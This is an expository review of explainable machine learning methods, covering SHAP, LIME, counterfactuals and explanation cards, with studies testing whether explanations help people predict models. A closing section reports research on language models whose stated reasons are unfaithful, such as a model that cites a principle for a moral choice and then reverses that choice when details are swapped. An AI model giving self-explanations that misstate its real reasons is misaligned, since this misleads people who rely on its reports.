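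Bell and colleagues also suggest that black-box models may be both the clearest and the most accurate, but their housing results give little support for this. The random forest that participants saw had a precision of 78%, the same as the decision tree. The 85% came from XGBoost, another opaque model, which participants did not have to understand.

The mistake with the tree diagrams is harder to dismiss, because many participants made it even though they had the whole model in front of them, worked in the relevant field and had instructions for reading the diagram. A school that replaced its opaque model with a decision tree would also have to teach its staff that the first question in a tree isn't necessarily the most important one.

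## Explanations added to opaque models

A lender that keeps its random forest or neural network can still try to explain what the model does. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) point out that a simple model is its own best explanation, whereas a complex one needs a second, simpler model that approximates it. Adding such post-hoc explanations does not reduce the original model's accuracy. Most explain a single decision. Feature attributions divide the output among the predictors, and counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have led to a different decision.

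### Dividing an output among the predictors

SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method of feature attribution, comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. SHAP treats the predictors as the team and divides among them the difference between the model's output for one applicant and its average output over a set of cases, called the baseline.

The lender's logistic model isn't opaque, but it works as an example because its arithmetic is easy to follow. Suppose half of all applicants have no late payments and half have four, half earn $50,000 and half earn $100,000, and late payments are unrelated to income. For applicants with no late payments, the model predicts a risk of 12% at the lower income and 5% at the higher. For those with four, it predicts 50% and 27%. The baseline is the average of these four risks, 23.5%. An applicant with four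 late payments and an income of $50,000 is therefore 26.5 points above the baseline, and SHAP divides those points between late payments and income.

It adds her predictors one at a time. With late payments set to four and income left to vary, the average risk is 38.5%, which is a point on a partial dependence curve. With only her income set, the average is 31%. How much each predictor adds depends on which comes first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders:

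| Order | Added by late payments | Added by income |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments first | 38.5 − 23.5 = 15 | 50 − 38.5 = 11.5 |
| Income first | 50 − 31 = 19 | 31 − 23.5 = 7.5 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 17 | 9.5 |

For d predictors, the Shapley formula for predictor j is:

φ_j = sum over every group J without j of [|J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d!] × [v(J and j) − v(J)]

Here v(J) is the average output when only the predictors in J have the applicant's values, and |J| is the number of predictors in J. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of J come before j. With two predictors, this share is always one half. With 20 predictors there are more than a million groups, so programs usually estimate the values from samples. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents a fast way to compute the values exactly for models built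 from decision trees.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once. The baseline and the attributions must add up to the model's output, a property known as additivity or completeness. A predictor missing from the case must get an attribution of zero. If the model changes so that a predictor contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs, its attribution must not fall.

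The proof doesn't settle how to fill in the predictors that are not yet set. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) note in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that different choices give different Shapley values. The usual choice is to draw the missing values from the whole dataset, so the program may run the model on combinations that no real applicant has.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the local linear approximation that Fleisher defends. LIME's coefficients describe how the model behaves near one case, whereas SHAP values show how each predictor contributes to the difference between the model's prediction for that case and its average prediction.

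### The nearest case with a different result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand an automated decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. A counterfactual explanation is the input closest to the person's own that would change the model's decision. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of Alice, who earns $20,000 and would have been eligible for a loan if she had earned $35,000.

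A program needs a measure of distance to find the nearest input. If the lender's limit is again 30% and the explanation may change only one predictor, the applicant with four late payments and $50,000 needs either two fewer late payments or an income of about $92,400. Having fewer late payments is the nearer change if the program counts $10,000 of income as equal to one late payment (2 units against 4.2), but the higher income is nearer if it counts $25,000 as equal to one (1.7 units against 2). Under either measure, the lender might well prefer to mention the higher income, since the applicant can't undo a late payment.

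Amgoud and Cooper prove that no explanation method can have every property one might want. For example, no method can always return an explanation, use only values that the person doesn't already have, and guarantee a different decision whatever the person's other predictors are. The usual kind of counterfactual lacks that guarantee, so an income of $35,000 is enough for Alice as long as nothing else about her changes.

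### An attribution is not an effect

In the SHAP example, late payments received 17 points, which is their share of the difference in risk between the applicant and the average applicant, who also has some late payments. Without her late payments, the applicant's risk would fall by 38 points, to 12%, rather than by 17.

A positive attribution doesn't necessarily mean that raising the predictor would raise the output. Suppose the model is f = x², where x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. The outputs are 1, 0 and 1, so the baseline, which is the average output, is 2/3. Because x is the only predictor, SHAP assigns it the whole difference between the output and the baseline, which is 1 − 2/3 = +1/3 at both x = 1 and x = −1. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 increases the output to 1.21, while raising it from −1 to −0.9 reduces the output to 0.81.

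The size of an attribution is also a poor guide to how the output responds to x. At x = 0 the attribution is −2/3, the largest in magnitude of the three, although moving x by 0.1 in either direction changes the output by only 0.01. For a new case with x = 0.816, the attribution is about zero because the output almost exactly equals the baseline, even though the output is rising steeply there. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example with two predictors in which any change to the first predictor changes the output, whatever happens to the second, yet the first predictor's SHAP value is zero.

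The SHAP arithmetic is correct in all of these cases. Bordt and von Luxburg explain that the values have no connection with the model's slope around a case, although many people believe they describe how the model behaves there.

### Why attributions may be no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem affects a large class of methods and models. Their theorems apply to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of one-predictor functions, each predictor gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the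 case in question.

The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain, for any behaviour someone might ask about near the case being explained, models that behave that way there and consist of a few linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size easily satisfy this condition. Finally, the baseline must include some cases outside that neighbourhood, as it nearly always does.

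Under these conditions, a predictor's attribution and the model's behaviour near the case can be combined in any way. The example with x² shows how the proof works. Each row below is a model that equals x² close to x = 1 but may do something else far away:

| Output at x = −1 | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 1 | Baseline | SHAP value at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | +1/3 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
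| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

At x = 1, a small increase in x has the same effect in all four models, but the attribution can be positive, zero or negative. The same method can also produce two models with the same attribution but opposite slopes.

Suppose an analyst uses the attribution for income to judge whether a small raise would lower or increase an applicant's estimated risk. If her rule is right at least 80% of the time for every model in which the raise lowers the risk, then it is right at most 20% of the time for some models in which the raise increases the risk. She could do as well by ignoring the attribution and randomly answering "lowers" 80% of the time.

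Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers inferred from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measure of patients' survival. The theorem shows that the values alone can't support that inference.

A guarantee for every model in a rich class is a demanding standard, and actual training might never produce the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also examined how often attributions mislead on average. For random curves of the form ax² − x, with a suitable baseline, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten small neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval. For individual cases, they tested whether attributions could show if raising a predictor would increase the output more than lowering it, and if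 the output was especially sensitive to that predictor. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. LIME and the plain slope did much better on some of the tabular tasks.

The theorems don't rule out every reliable method. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. The slope is reliable for small enough changes. Anyone who can run the model can also change the input and see what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check ten predictors for sensitivity to a 5% change, provided that the output can't change faster than the inputs. The check would give no false alarms and detect more than 90% of real effects. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of predictors, but questions about one raise for one applicant take only a few runs, so an engineer at the bank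 has little reason to answer them with SHAP. An applicant can't run the model, so she depends on the bank to ask the right question for her.

### How much an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, judge an explanation by what it adds to what the recipient already knows. Suppose a loan applicant knows only that the lender uses a decision tree. If the lender refuses her, she can rule out all trees that would have approved her. An explanation is informative, in their sense, if it also narrows down what the remaining trees could predict for other cases. More exactly, if other cases are sampled at random, there must be some chance that the trees consistent with both the refusal and the explanation can produce fewer patterns of predictions on that sample than the trees consistent with the refusal alone.

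By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if the tree's depth is unlimited. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that exactly match hers on at least one feature. A deep enough tree can assign any predictions to a finite number of other people by using tiny regions that contain none of those inputs, so her explanation doesn't rule out any pattern of decisions about them. The same argument applies to explanations for any finite number of applicants.

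SHAP values become informative if the recipient knows that the tree has at most a certain depth. A tree with ten levels has too few end points to fit arbitrary predictions for thousands of people and also match the recipient's SHAP values. Günther and colleagues find the same for slopes, which are informative only if the recipient knows that they can't change arbitrarily fast. In general, these explanations are informative only if the function is simple enough and the recipient knows that it is.

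This is less damaging in one respect, because every tree a lender trains has a limited depth. But the definition of "informative" is also easy to satisfy. If the applicant knew that the tree had at most 50 levels, her SHAP values would count as informative, even though such a tree can have about a quadrillion end points and she would learn almost nothing useful. Günther and colleagues say that an explanation must be informative to be useful, but that this isn't enough, and they don't yet measure how much information an explanation carries. They also consider only what a recipient can rule out with certainty. Someone who knows which models lenders usually train might still draw conclusions that are probably right.

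The exact nearest counterfactual is an exception because it is informative for trees of any depth. If the nearest approved case is a certain distance from a refused applicant, the model must refuse every case closer to her. In practice, programs search for a close case without proving that it is the closest, and such counterfactuals are uninformative for complex models. The applicant wants to know how far approval extends beyond the nearest approved case, but even the exact counterfactual shows only where she would still be refused.

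### What an explanation card adds

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) describes a loan applicant who is 32, earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her the loan and suggests raising her balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year to reach that balance by age 34.

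Her plan assumes monotonicity, meaning that a balance above $14,000 or a higher income can't turn the approval back into a refusal. It also assumes stability, meaning that the advice will still hold after other facts about her change. She may also assume that the bank would give similar applicants the same advice. Any of these assumptions may be false. The counterfactual guarantees approval only for a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $14,000. By the time she has the money, she will be 34 and earn $55,000, and a random forest that approves the 32-year-old could still refuse her.

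An explanation card gives advice on changing a model's decision and states how far that advice extends. In an example from Günther and colleagues, based on German credit records, the model refuses an applicant who has no savings. The card advises the applicant to save 100 marks. It adds that any larger amount will also do, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, a condition the applicant might never have guessed. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or more dependants could change the decision. The card also describes which similar applicants would get the same advice.

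The card for SHAP is for a doctor who uses a model of heart disease. In one example, the SHAP values for age rise with age among a patient's 50 nearest neighbours, yet the patient's predicted risk falls as age increases. This can happen because the values for other predictors, such as chest pain during exercise, may also change with age. The card therefore adds upper and lower limits on how much the prediction for any patient in that neighbourhood changes when only age changes. If the limits are far apart, the doctor knows not to read the SHAP plot as a description of the prediction.

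The cards address part of the criticism. Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactuals are informative when they come with a stated region of stability, as are SHAP values that stay nearly constant over a stated region. But the useful information comes from extra checks of the model. The limits on the SHAP card come from changing age and running the model again, a direct test of the kind Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. A doctor who has those limits may not need the SHAP values.

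The German loan card covers an easy case because its model is a single decision tree, whose branches already show where each decision applies. With a more complicated model, the region of stability may be tiny, and the card would then serve as a warning but not help the applicant. The card also can't show whether the bank will still use the same model in two years. Günther and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether cards reduce misreadings.

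### When attributions describe the model correctly

Attributions are exact for additive models that have no terms for pairs of predictors. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that, for these models, the usual version of SHAP recovers each predictor's curve up to a constant, even if the predictors are related. The lender's logistic model is additive on the log-odds scale. In the example with four groups, every applicant with four late payments gets an attribution of 0.5 × (4 − 2) = +1 for them on that scale. On the probability scale, the attribution is 17 points for an applicant earning $50,000 and 13 for one earning $100,000, because SHAP splits the interaction between the two predictors.

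Bordt and von Luxburg propose reporting interactions separately, with extra terms for pairs, triples and larger groups of predictors. The explanation is exact once its terms cover the largest interaction in the model. But a random forest they trained to predict people's incomes depended on interactions among many predictors, and an explanation with ten predictors can have 1,023 terms, too many for anyone to take in.

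SHAP is most accurate for additive models, but a lender has little need for it there because people can read those models directly. A complicated model may still be nearly additive for the cases that matter, and SHAP values can reveal this. If applicants with the same income always get nearly the same attribution for income, interactions with other predictors have little effect on that attribution.

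Lundberg and colleagues also argue that an opaque model with explanations can be clearer than a simple model of the wrong shape. They simulated deaths that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the effect of body mass index more curved, a linear model gave more and more weight to predictors that had nothing to do with the deaths. This is a good argument against fitting a straight line to curved data, but an additive model could also have followed the curve, and people could have read it without SHAP.

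Most models are neither additive nor as contrived as those in the proofs, so researchers have tried to measure how faithful attributions are in practice. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports rank correlations, on which random attributions score about 0 and perfect ones would score 1. On California housing data, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71. On wine quality data, with 11 correlated chemical measurements as predictors, they scored only 0.29 and 0.31. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found that attributions, especially LIME's, tended to be less faithful for cases that the models got wrong, which are the cases where someone checking a decision most needs an accurate explanation.

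*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when predictors are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. In a simulation with two equally important predictors, their order flipped about half the time. In the lender's model, late card payments and late loan payments would be such a pair. An applicant might learn that her card payments counted most and then, after a routine retraining, that her loan payments did, even though neither her record nor her risk had changed.

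Comparing several explanation methods is only a partial check. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) point out that several methods can agree and all be wrong, and that there is usually no known correct explanation to compare an attribution with. They would count agreement between methods as a reason for trust only if each method first gives consistent explanations for comparable cases.

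### Using attributions to find errors

Günther and colleagues accept that even uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data and finding faults. A misleading explanation does more harm to a loan applicant, who may spend two years saving for a loan she won't get, than to an engineer, who loses an afternoon following a false lead.

Lundberg and colleagues built a model to predict how long hospital procedures would take, using records of 147,000 procedures with 2,185 predictors. They trained it on the first year of data and ran it on the next three years as if the hospital were using it. They then applied SHAP to the model's error on each procedure, rather than to its prediction, so that each predictor got a share of the error, and plotted these shares over time.

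As a test, the researchers swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the records. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the share of the error attributed to room 6 changed visibly when the labels were swapped. The plots also revealed two problems that the researchers had not introduced. The error linked to general anaesthesia rose sharply for a time, which the researchers traced to a temporary configuration fault in the hospital's record system. A predictor for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, gradually went from reducing the error to increasing it, because new technology and staff changes had altered how long one treatment for the disorder took.

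The impossibility theorems don't undermine this use of SHAP, because the researchers weren't trying to infer what the model would predict if a patient moved to another room. They looked for a sudden or steady change in one predictor's share of the error, then searched the hospital's records for the cause. Explanations likewise prompted the researchers in the Covid-19 study to test the X-ray markers by swapping them. It's unclear how much SHAP added in the hospital example, because Lundberg and colleagues compared it with the model's overall error. A chart of the average error for each operating room might also have exposed the swapped labels, although few engineers would draw such a chart for each of 2,185 predictors.

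## Predicting a model's output as a test of understanding

An accurate explanation of a model may not teach anyone anything, so researchers who want to know whether people understand the model usually give them a new case and ask what the model will output. They can easily score the answers by running the model on the same case. But a correct answer doesn't show that the person understood the explanation. If the model evaluates loan applications, for example, the person may just know enough about loans to guess what any sensible model would do. The same problem arises when researchers use language models in place of people, as they now often do.

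### Why researchers ask for predictions

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) justify the method in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* with the example of a linear model. They argue that people call such a model interpretable because they can picture how it works and so predict its output for any input. By the same reasoning, someone who studies explanations of an opaque model and then correctly predicts its outputs for new cases has learned the model's rules. This is close to Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's view that people understand something if they can answer what-if questions about it.

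Prediction also tests both whether an explanation is faithful and whether people can use it. Someone given all of a neural network's parameters would score poorly, and so would someone told only that late payments are bad. Asking people whether an explanation seems clear would be easier, but their answers can be misleading. Participants in Chromik and colleagues' lending game felt that explanations had helped them but still did poorly on the questions.

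Many of these tests go back to a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who proposed two kinds. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. For example, the lender's logistic model approves applicants whose risk is below 30%, and a person could be asked whether it approves someone with three late payments and an income of $70,000. It does, because the log-odds are −0.9, which is a risk of 29%. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input and its output, then predicts the output after the input changes. For example, the person could be told that the model refuses an applicant with four late payments and an income of $50,000, then asked whether it would approve her with three. It wouldn't, because her risk would still be 38%.

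Doshi-Velez and Kim's own version of the counterfactual test asked people to edit the input until the output changed. This is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know, but it takes more work to run. Researchers still use both versions. The scores from the two are not comparable, because someone who guesses between two outputs will be right half the time, while a random edit may rarely change the model's decision.

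"Simulation" has a looser meaning here than in Lipton's levels of transparency, because these tests count a correct prediction however the person reached it.

### Isolating what an explanation adds

Suppose people study explanations of a model's decisions and then predict 80% of its outputs correctly. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) gives several reasons why that figure reveals little about the explanations. An explanation of the test case may contain the answer. LIME, for example, displays a predicted probability, so people can read the model's output from it. People may also have learned from the examples and ignored the explanations. And if the model is right 80% of the time, anyone who knows the correct answers can score 80% by giving them, without knowing anything about the model.

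Hase and Bansal's forward test has four steps:

1. A participant studies 16 examples, each with the correct answer and the model's prediction.
2. The participant predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. The participant studies the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. The participant predicts the model's output for the same new cases again.

The change in accuracy between the second and fourth steps is the estimated effect of the explanations. The test cases differ from the explained ones, so no explanation reveals an answer. The counterfactual test has two rounds. In both, participants see a case, the correct answer, the model's prediction and an altered version of the case, and predict the model's output for the altered version. In the second round, they also see an explanation of the original prediction.

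Hase and Bansal chose the forward test cases so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half, so a participant who always gave the true label would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, each alteration had a 50% chance of leaving the model's prediction unchanged, so repeating the original prediction was no better than guessing. Participants also had to answer every question, because otherwise a method that explained a few cases very well could have looked better than one that explained most cases fairly well.

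### Film reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They collected 1,103 responses in the forward test and 1,063 in the counterfactual test. One task was to predict whether a neural network would classify an excerpt from a film review as positive or negative. The other was to predict whether a network would classify a person as earning more than $50,000, based on a census record.

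The students saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME listed the most influential words or predictors with their weights. Anchor gave a rule that nearly guaranteed the same prediction for similar cases. The prototype method showed a typical example that the network scored as similar, and the decision-boundary method showed a series of edits that would reverse the prediction. A composite explanation combined all four. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the same responses grouped first by type of data and then by type of test.

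| | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only the gains from LIME on tabular data and from prototypes in the counterfactual test were statistically significant. The margins of error were about plus or minus 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed effects large enough to matter. The two significant results are also uncertain, because with twenty comparisons, about one would pass the usual threshold by chance even if no explanation helped anyone. In addition, the prototype method is itself a neural network, so the students who used it were predicting a different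 model from the other students.

One of the film reviews shows how an explanation can be correct and still not help. The network gave a positive rating to a review that called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". It switched to negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and two other words were changed. Only 7 of the students' 13 answers were correct after they had seen explanations. Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet", which meant that similar reviews containing that word would almost certainly get a positive rating. It gave no information about what would happen if the word were removed. Similarly, a loan applicant who learns that her high income was enough for approval still doesn't know whether a lower income would have been enough too.

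The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the composite explanation got the highest ratings, although the composite did not clearly improve accuracy. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The study found no evidence that ratings were related to accuracy, though they may have been.

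### Heat maps of images

Colin and colleagues objected that Hase and Bansal's participants always took the test first without explanations and then saw the same material again, so practice could explain part of any improvement. This seems right, although it makes the small number of improvements more striking. To avoid this, Colin and colleagues assigned different people to each condition. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks.

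The explanations were heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a neural network. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions, with or without heat maps, and then predicted its output for seven new images. No heat maps appeared during the tests, because a heat map could reveal the answer without helping anyone understand the network. Colin and colleagues divided accuracy with explanations by accuracy without them and called the result the method's utility.

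In the first of three scenarios, the network was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The best of the six heat-map methods raised people's average accuracy from about 62% to 82%, a utility of 1.34. In the second scenario, the network sorted leaves into two plant families that look alike to most people, and the best methods raised accuracy from about 75% to 85%. In the third, the network confused two species of fox, and no method raised accuracy above the 60% people achieved without heat maps.

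Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows which part of an image influenced the network, but not which property of that part mattered. Anyone can guess the rule if the snow is highlighted, but if a fox's ear is highlighted, the network could have been responding to its length, shape or colour. They found that heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Their explanation is plausible but rests on three pairs of classes. Tabular data may pose less of a problem, since an attribution for income at least identifies the predictor.

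The study also compared utility with a standard measure of faithfulness, computed by removing the pixels that an explanation ranks as most important and checking how far the network's score falls. Methods with better faithfulness scores were no more useful, and possibly less so. People evidently need more from an explanation than faithfulness, but flaws in the measure may partly explain this result, because deleting pixels creates strange images and different ways of filling the gaps favour different methods.

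### How people use rules and weights

Accuracy scores don't show how people reach their predictions. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 24 students to think aloud while predicting neural networks' decisions about wine and mushrooms. Each network used six predictors. The explanation approximated the whole network with either the weights of a linear model or a small decision tree.

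Few people calculated exactly with the weights. Some multiplied and added roughly, skipping the predictors that made little difference. Others ignored the numbers, remembered only which predictors pushed the result up or down, and judged by eye whether each value was high or low. With a tree, people followed the path and compared one value at a time with its threshold. When they had to change the network's decision by editing one value, some moved the first or last predictor on the path across its threshold. Others repeated an edit from an earlier case, which was quick but often wrong.

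Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people who failed questions about the explanations, which left 340 participants in the main study. Each participant made 40 predictions and 40 edits, some with the explanation on the screen and some from memory. For mushrooms, people correctly predicted 78.7% of the network's decisions with the tree in view and 65.6% with the weights in view. When people had to remember the tree, their accuracy fell to 63.9%. Weights were about as useful from memory as on the screen. For wine, people who remembered weights did better than people who remembered a tree (72.3% compared with 63.9%).

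Neither trees nor weights were better in general, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Trees worked better for the mushroom data, where the predictors' effects were less linear, and weights worked better for the wine data. A bank employee who can look at the explanation while working may do well with a tree, while one who has to remember it may do better with weights.

The edits were much less successful. For wine, they changed the network's decision in 43.6% of cases with weights and 26.8% with a tree. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that counterfactual tasks are harder because people have to reason backwards. That is probably part of the reason, and Lage and colleagues also found that people answered counterfactual questions more slowly and made more errors. But the explanations only approximated the networks, so someone who followed the tree perfectly and moved a value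 just past its threshold could still fail, because the network's threshold might be slightly further away. People who used trees made smaller changes, so some of their failures may reflect errors in the explanation rather than in their understanding of it.

### Language models that explain themselves

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that produces text. It can answer a question about a loan application and also write out its reasons, so explanations are easy to produce and read. But the stated reasons may not be the ones that determined the answer. The simulation test is a way to check this without looking inside the model. If the stated reasons did determine the answer, they should help someone predict how the model will answer similar questions.

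Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 18 models from five families, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Six of their seven datasets were tables about subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, income and employees leaving their jobs. The researchers turned each row into a short description and asked for a yes-or-no prediction. The seventh dataset contained moral choices about whom a car should hit. Each of the 7,000 test pairs combined an original question with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two predictors. Using real records for both questions, rather than editing one at random, makes descriptions of impossible people rare.

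The researchers gave a predictor the original question, the model's answer and the second question, and asked how the model would answer the second. The predictor did this once with the model's explanation of its first answer and once without. Because a predictor that already does well has little room to improve, they measured the gain as a share of the room available:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

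If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalized gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations have removed 30% of the errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 gives the same result.

Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions on average, with normalized gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. By dataset, the average gain ranged from 6% for the moral choices to 43% for diabetes. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations made no measurable difference or made the predictions worse. Five language models, not people, made the predictions, so the results show that the explanations contain usable information but not that a doctor or loan officer could use it.

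Mayne and colleagues classed between 5% and 15% of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second question wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. A reader who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would drive on again.

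Some prediction errors occur because a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, and no explanation can make such answers fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a predictor that knew each model's most likely answer would reach a normalized gain of only 78% for one model and 91% for another. The measured gains for these two models were about 35%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

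The researchers also replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the borrowed explanations still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Models that give the same answer may often have similar reasons, so the borrowed explanations could be largely true of the model too. Much of the benefit could also come from general information, such as which symptoms point to heart disease.

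The positive result may not extend beyond questions of this kind. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested models' explanations of their own mistakes and odd behaviour on open-ended prompts. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors, which ranged from a small model to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers then trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations contained specific, confident claims about what would change the behaviour, many of them wrong.

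A prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tells the model that a simulator will use its reasoning to predict its answer to a changed question, and asks it to include everything that might affect that answer. This could make explanations more complete, but it could also lead models to write whatever helps the simulator. That is a reason to test the explanations on people and on simulators not used in training.

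### The same test with people

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave similar tests to language models and people. They used yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. For each question they wrote follow-ups in seven ways, for example by adding a relevant fact or replacing "all" with "some". The 28 volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. They then made predictions when also shown GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

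The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could well be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. It is worrying that they became much more confident but hardly more accurate, although Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model.

The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up, and were little use when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't mentioned. Sometimes explanations led people away from a correct guess. One persuasive explanation compared mail carriers' work with more dangerous jobs but left out what a volunteer needed to know, and the volunteer took it to mean that GPT-4 would consider police officers' work dangerous.

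The language models that took the test gained far more, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because people had to guess every time, while the models seem to have been free to decline. Explanations could therefore raise the models' scores by making them more willing to answer. Even so, a researcher who tested only models would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations help people.

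### Reasons, sentences and single words

In a second paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared feature attributions with the reasons models gave for their own answers. Three small language models answered questions about passages from Wikipedia, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The attributions identified the words or sentences in a passage that had most influenced an answer. Hong and Roth put them into plain English so that GPT-5-mini could read all the explanations in the same form. The table shows how much more often GPT-5-mini predicted the exact answer, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

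| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence | 10 to 17 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| An attribution that another model had rewritten to read smoothly | 2 |
| The most influential word | −1 to 1 |

A single word rarely gives enough context to predict anything, even if its attribution is large. Smoother wording didn't help either, which is a reason for caution because people are more likely to believe a fluent explanation.

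Step-by-step reasoning was the most useful, but mostly because it contained information about the passage rather than about a particular model. Hong and Roth showed GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Reasoning from a Llama model raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24 points when it predicted that model's answers and by about 18 points when it predicted those of the other two, so roughly three-quarters of the benefit came from information about the passage. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which practically answered the follow-up question of when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded.

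### Models in place of people

Researchers use models as test subjects because experiments with people are slow and expensive. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed using models to screen explanations before testing them on people. For each kind of explanation, they trained a small model on the information that a participant would see and measured how well it learned to give the right answers. If the model learned nothing from an explanation, people were unlikely to learn from it either, so the researchers could leave it out of the experiment with people. When the trained models did much better with one kind of explanation than another, people did too, including in Hase and Bansal's forward test.

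Chen and colleagues intended the method to inform experiments with people, not replace them. The trained models lacked the biases that affect human reasoning, and their accuracy was not an estimate of human accuracy. Language models need no such training, so researchers can easily use them to replace people entirely, but the evidence for doing so is weak. In Hong and Roth's first study, the language model made the same yes-or-no prediction as the volunteers only about 60% of the time, when coin tosses would have agreed 50% of the time.

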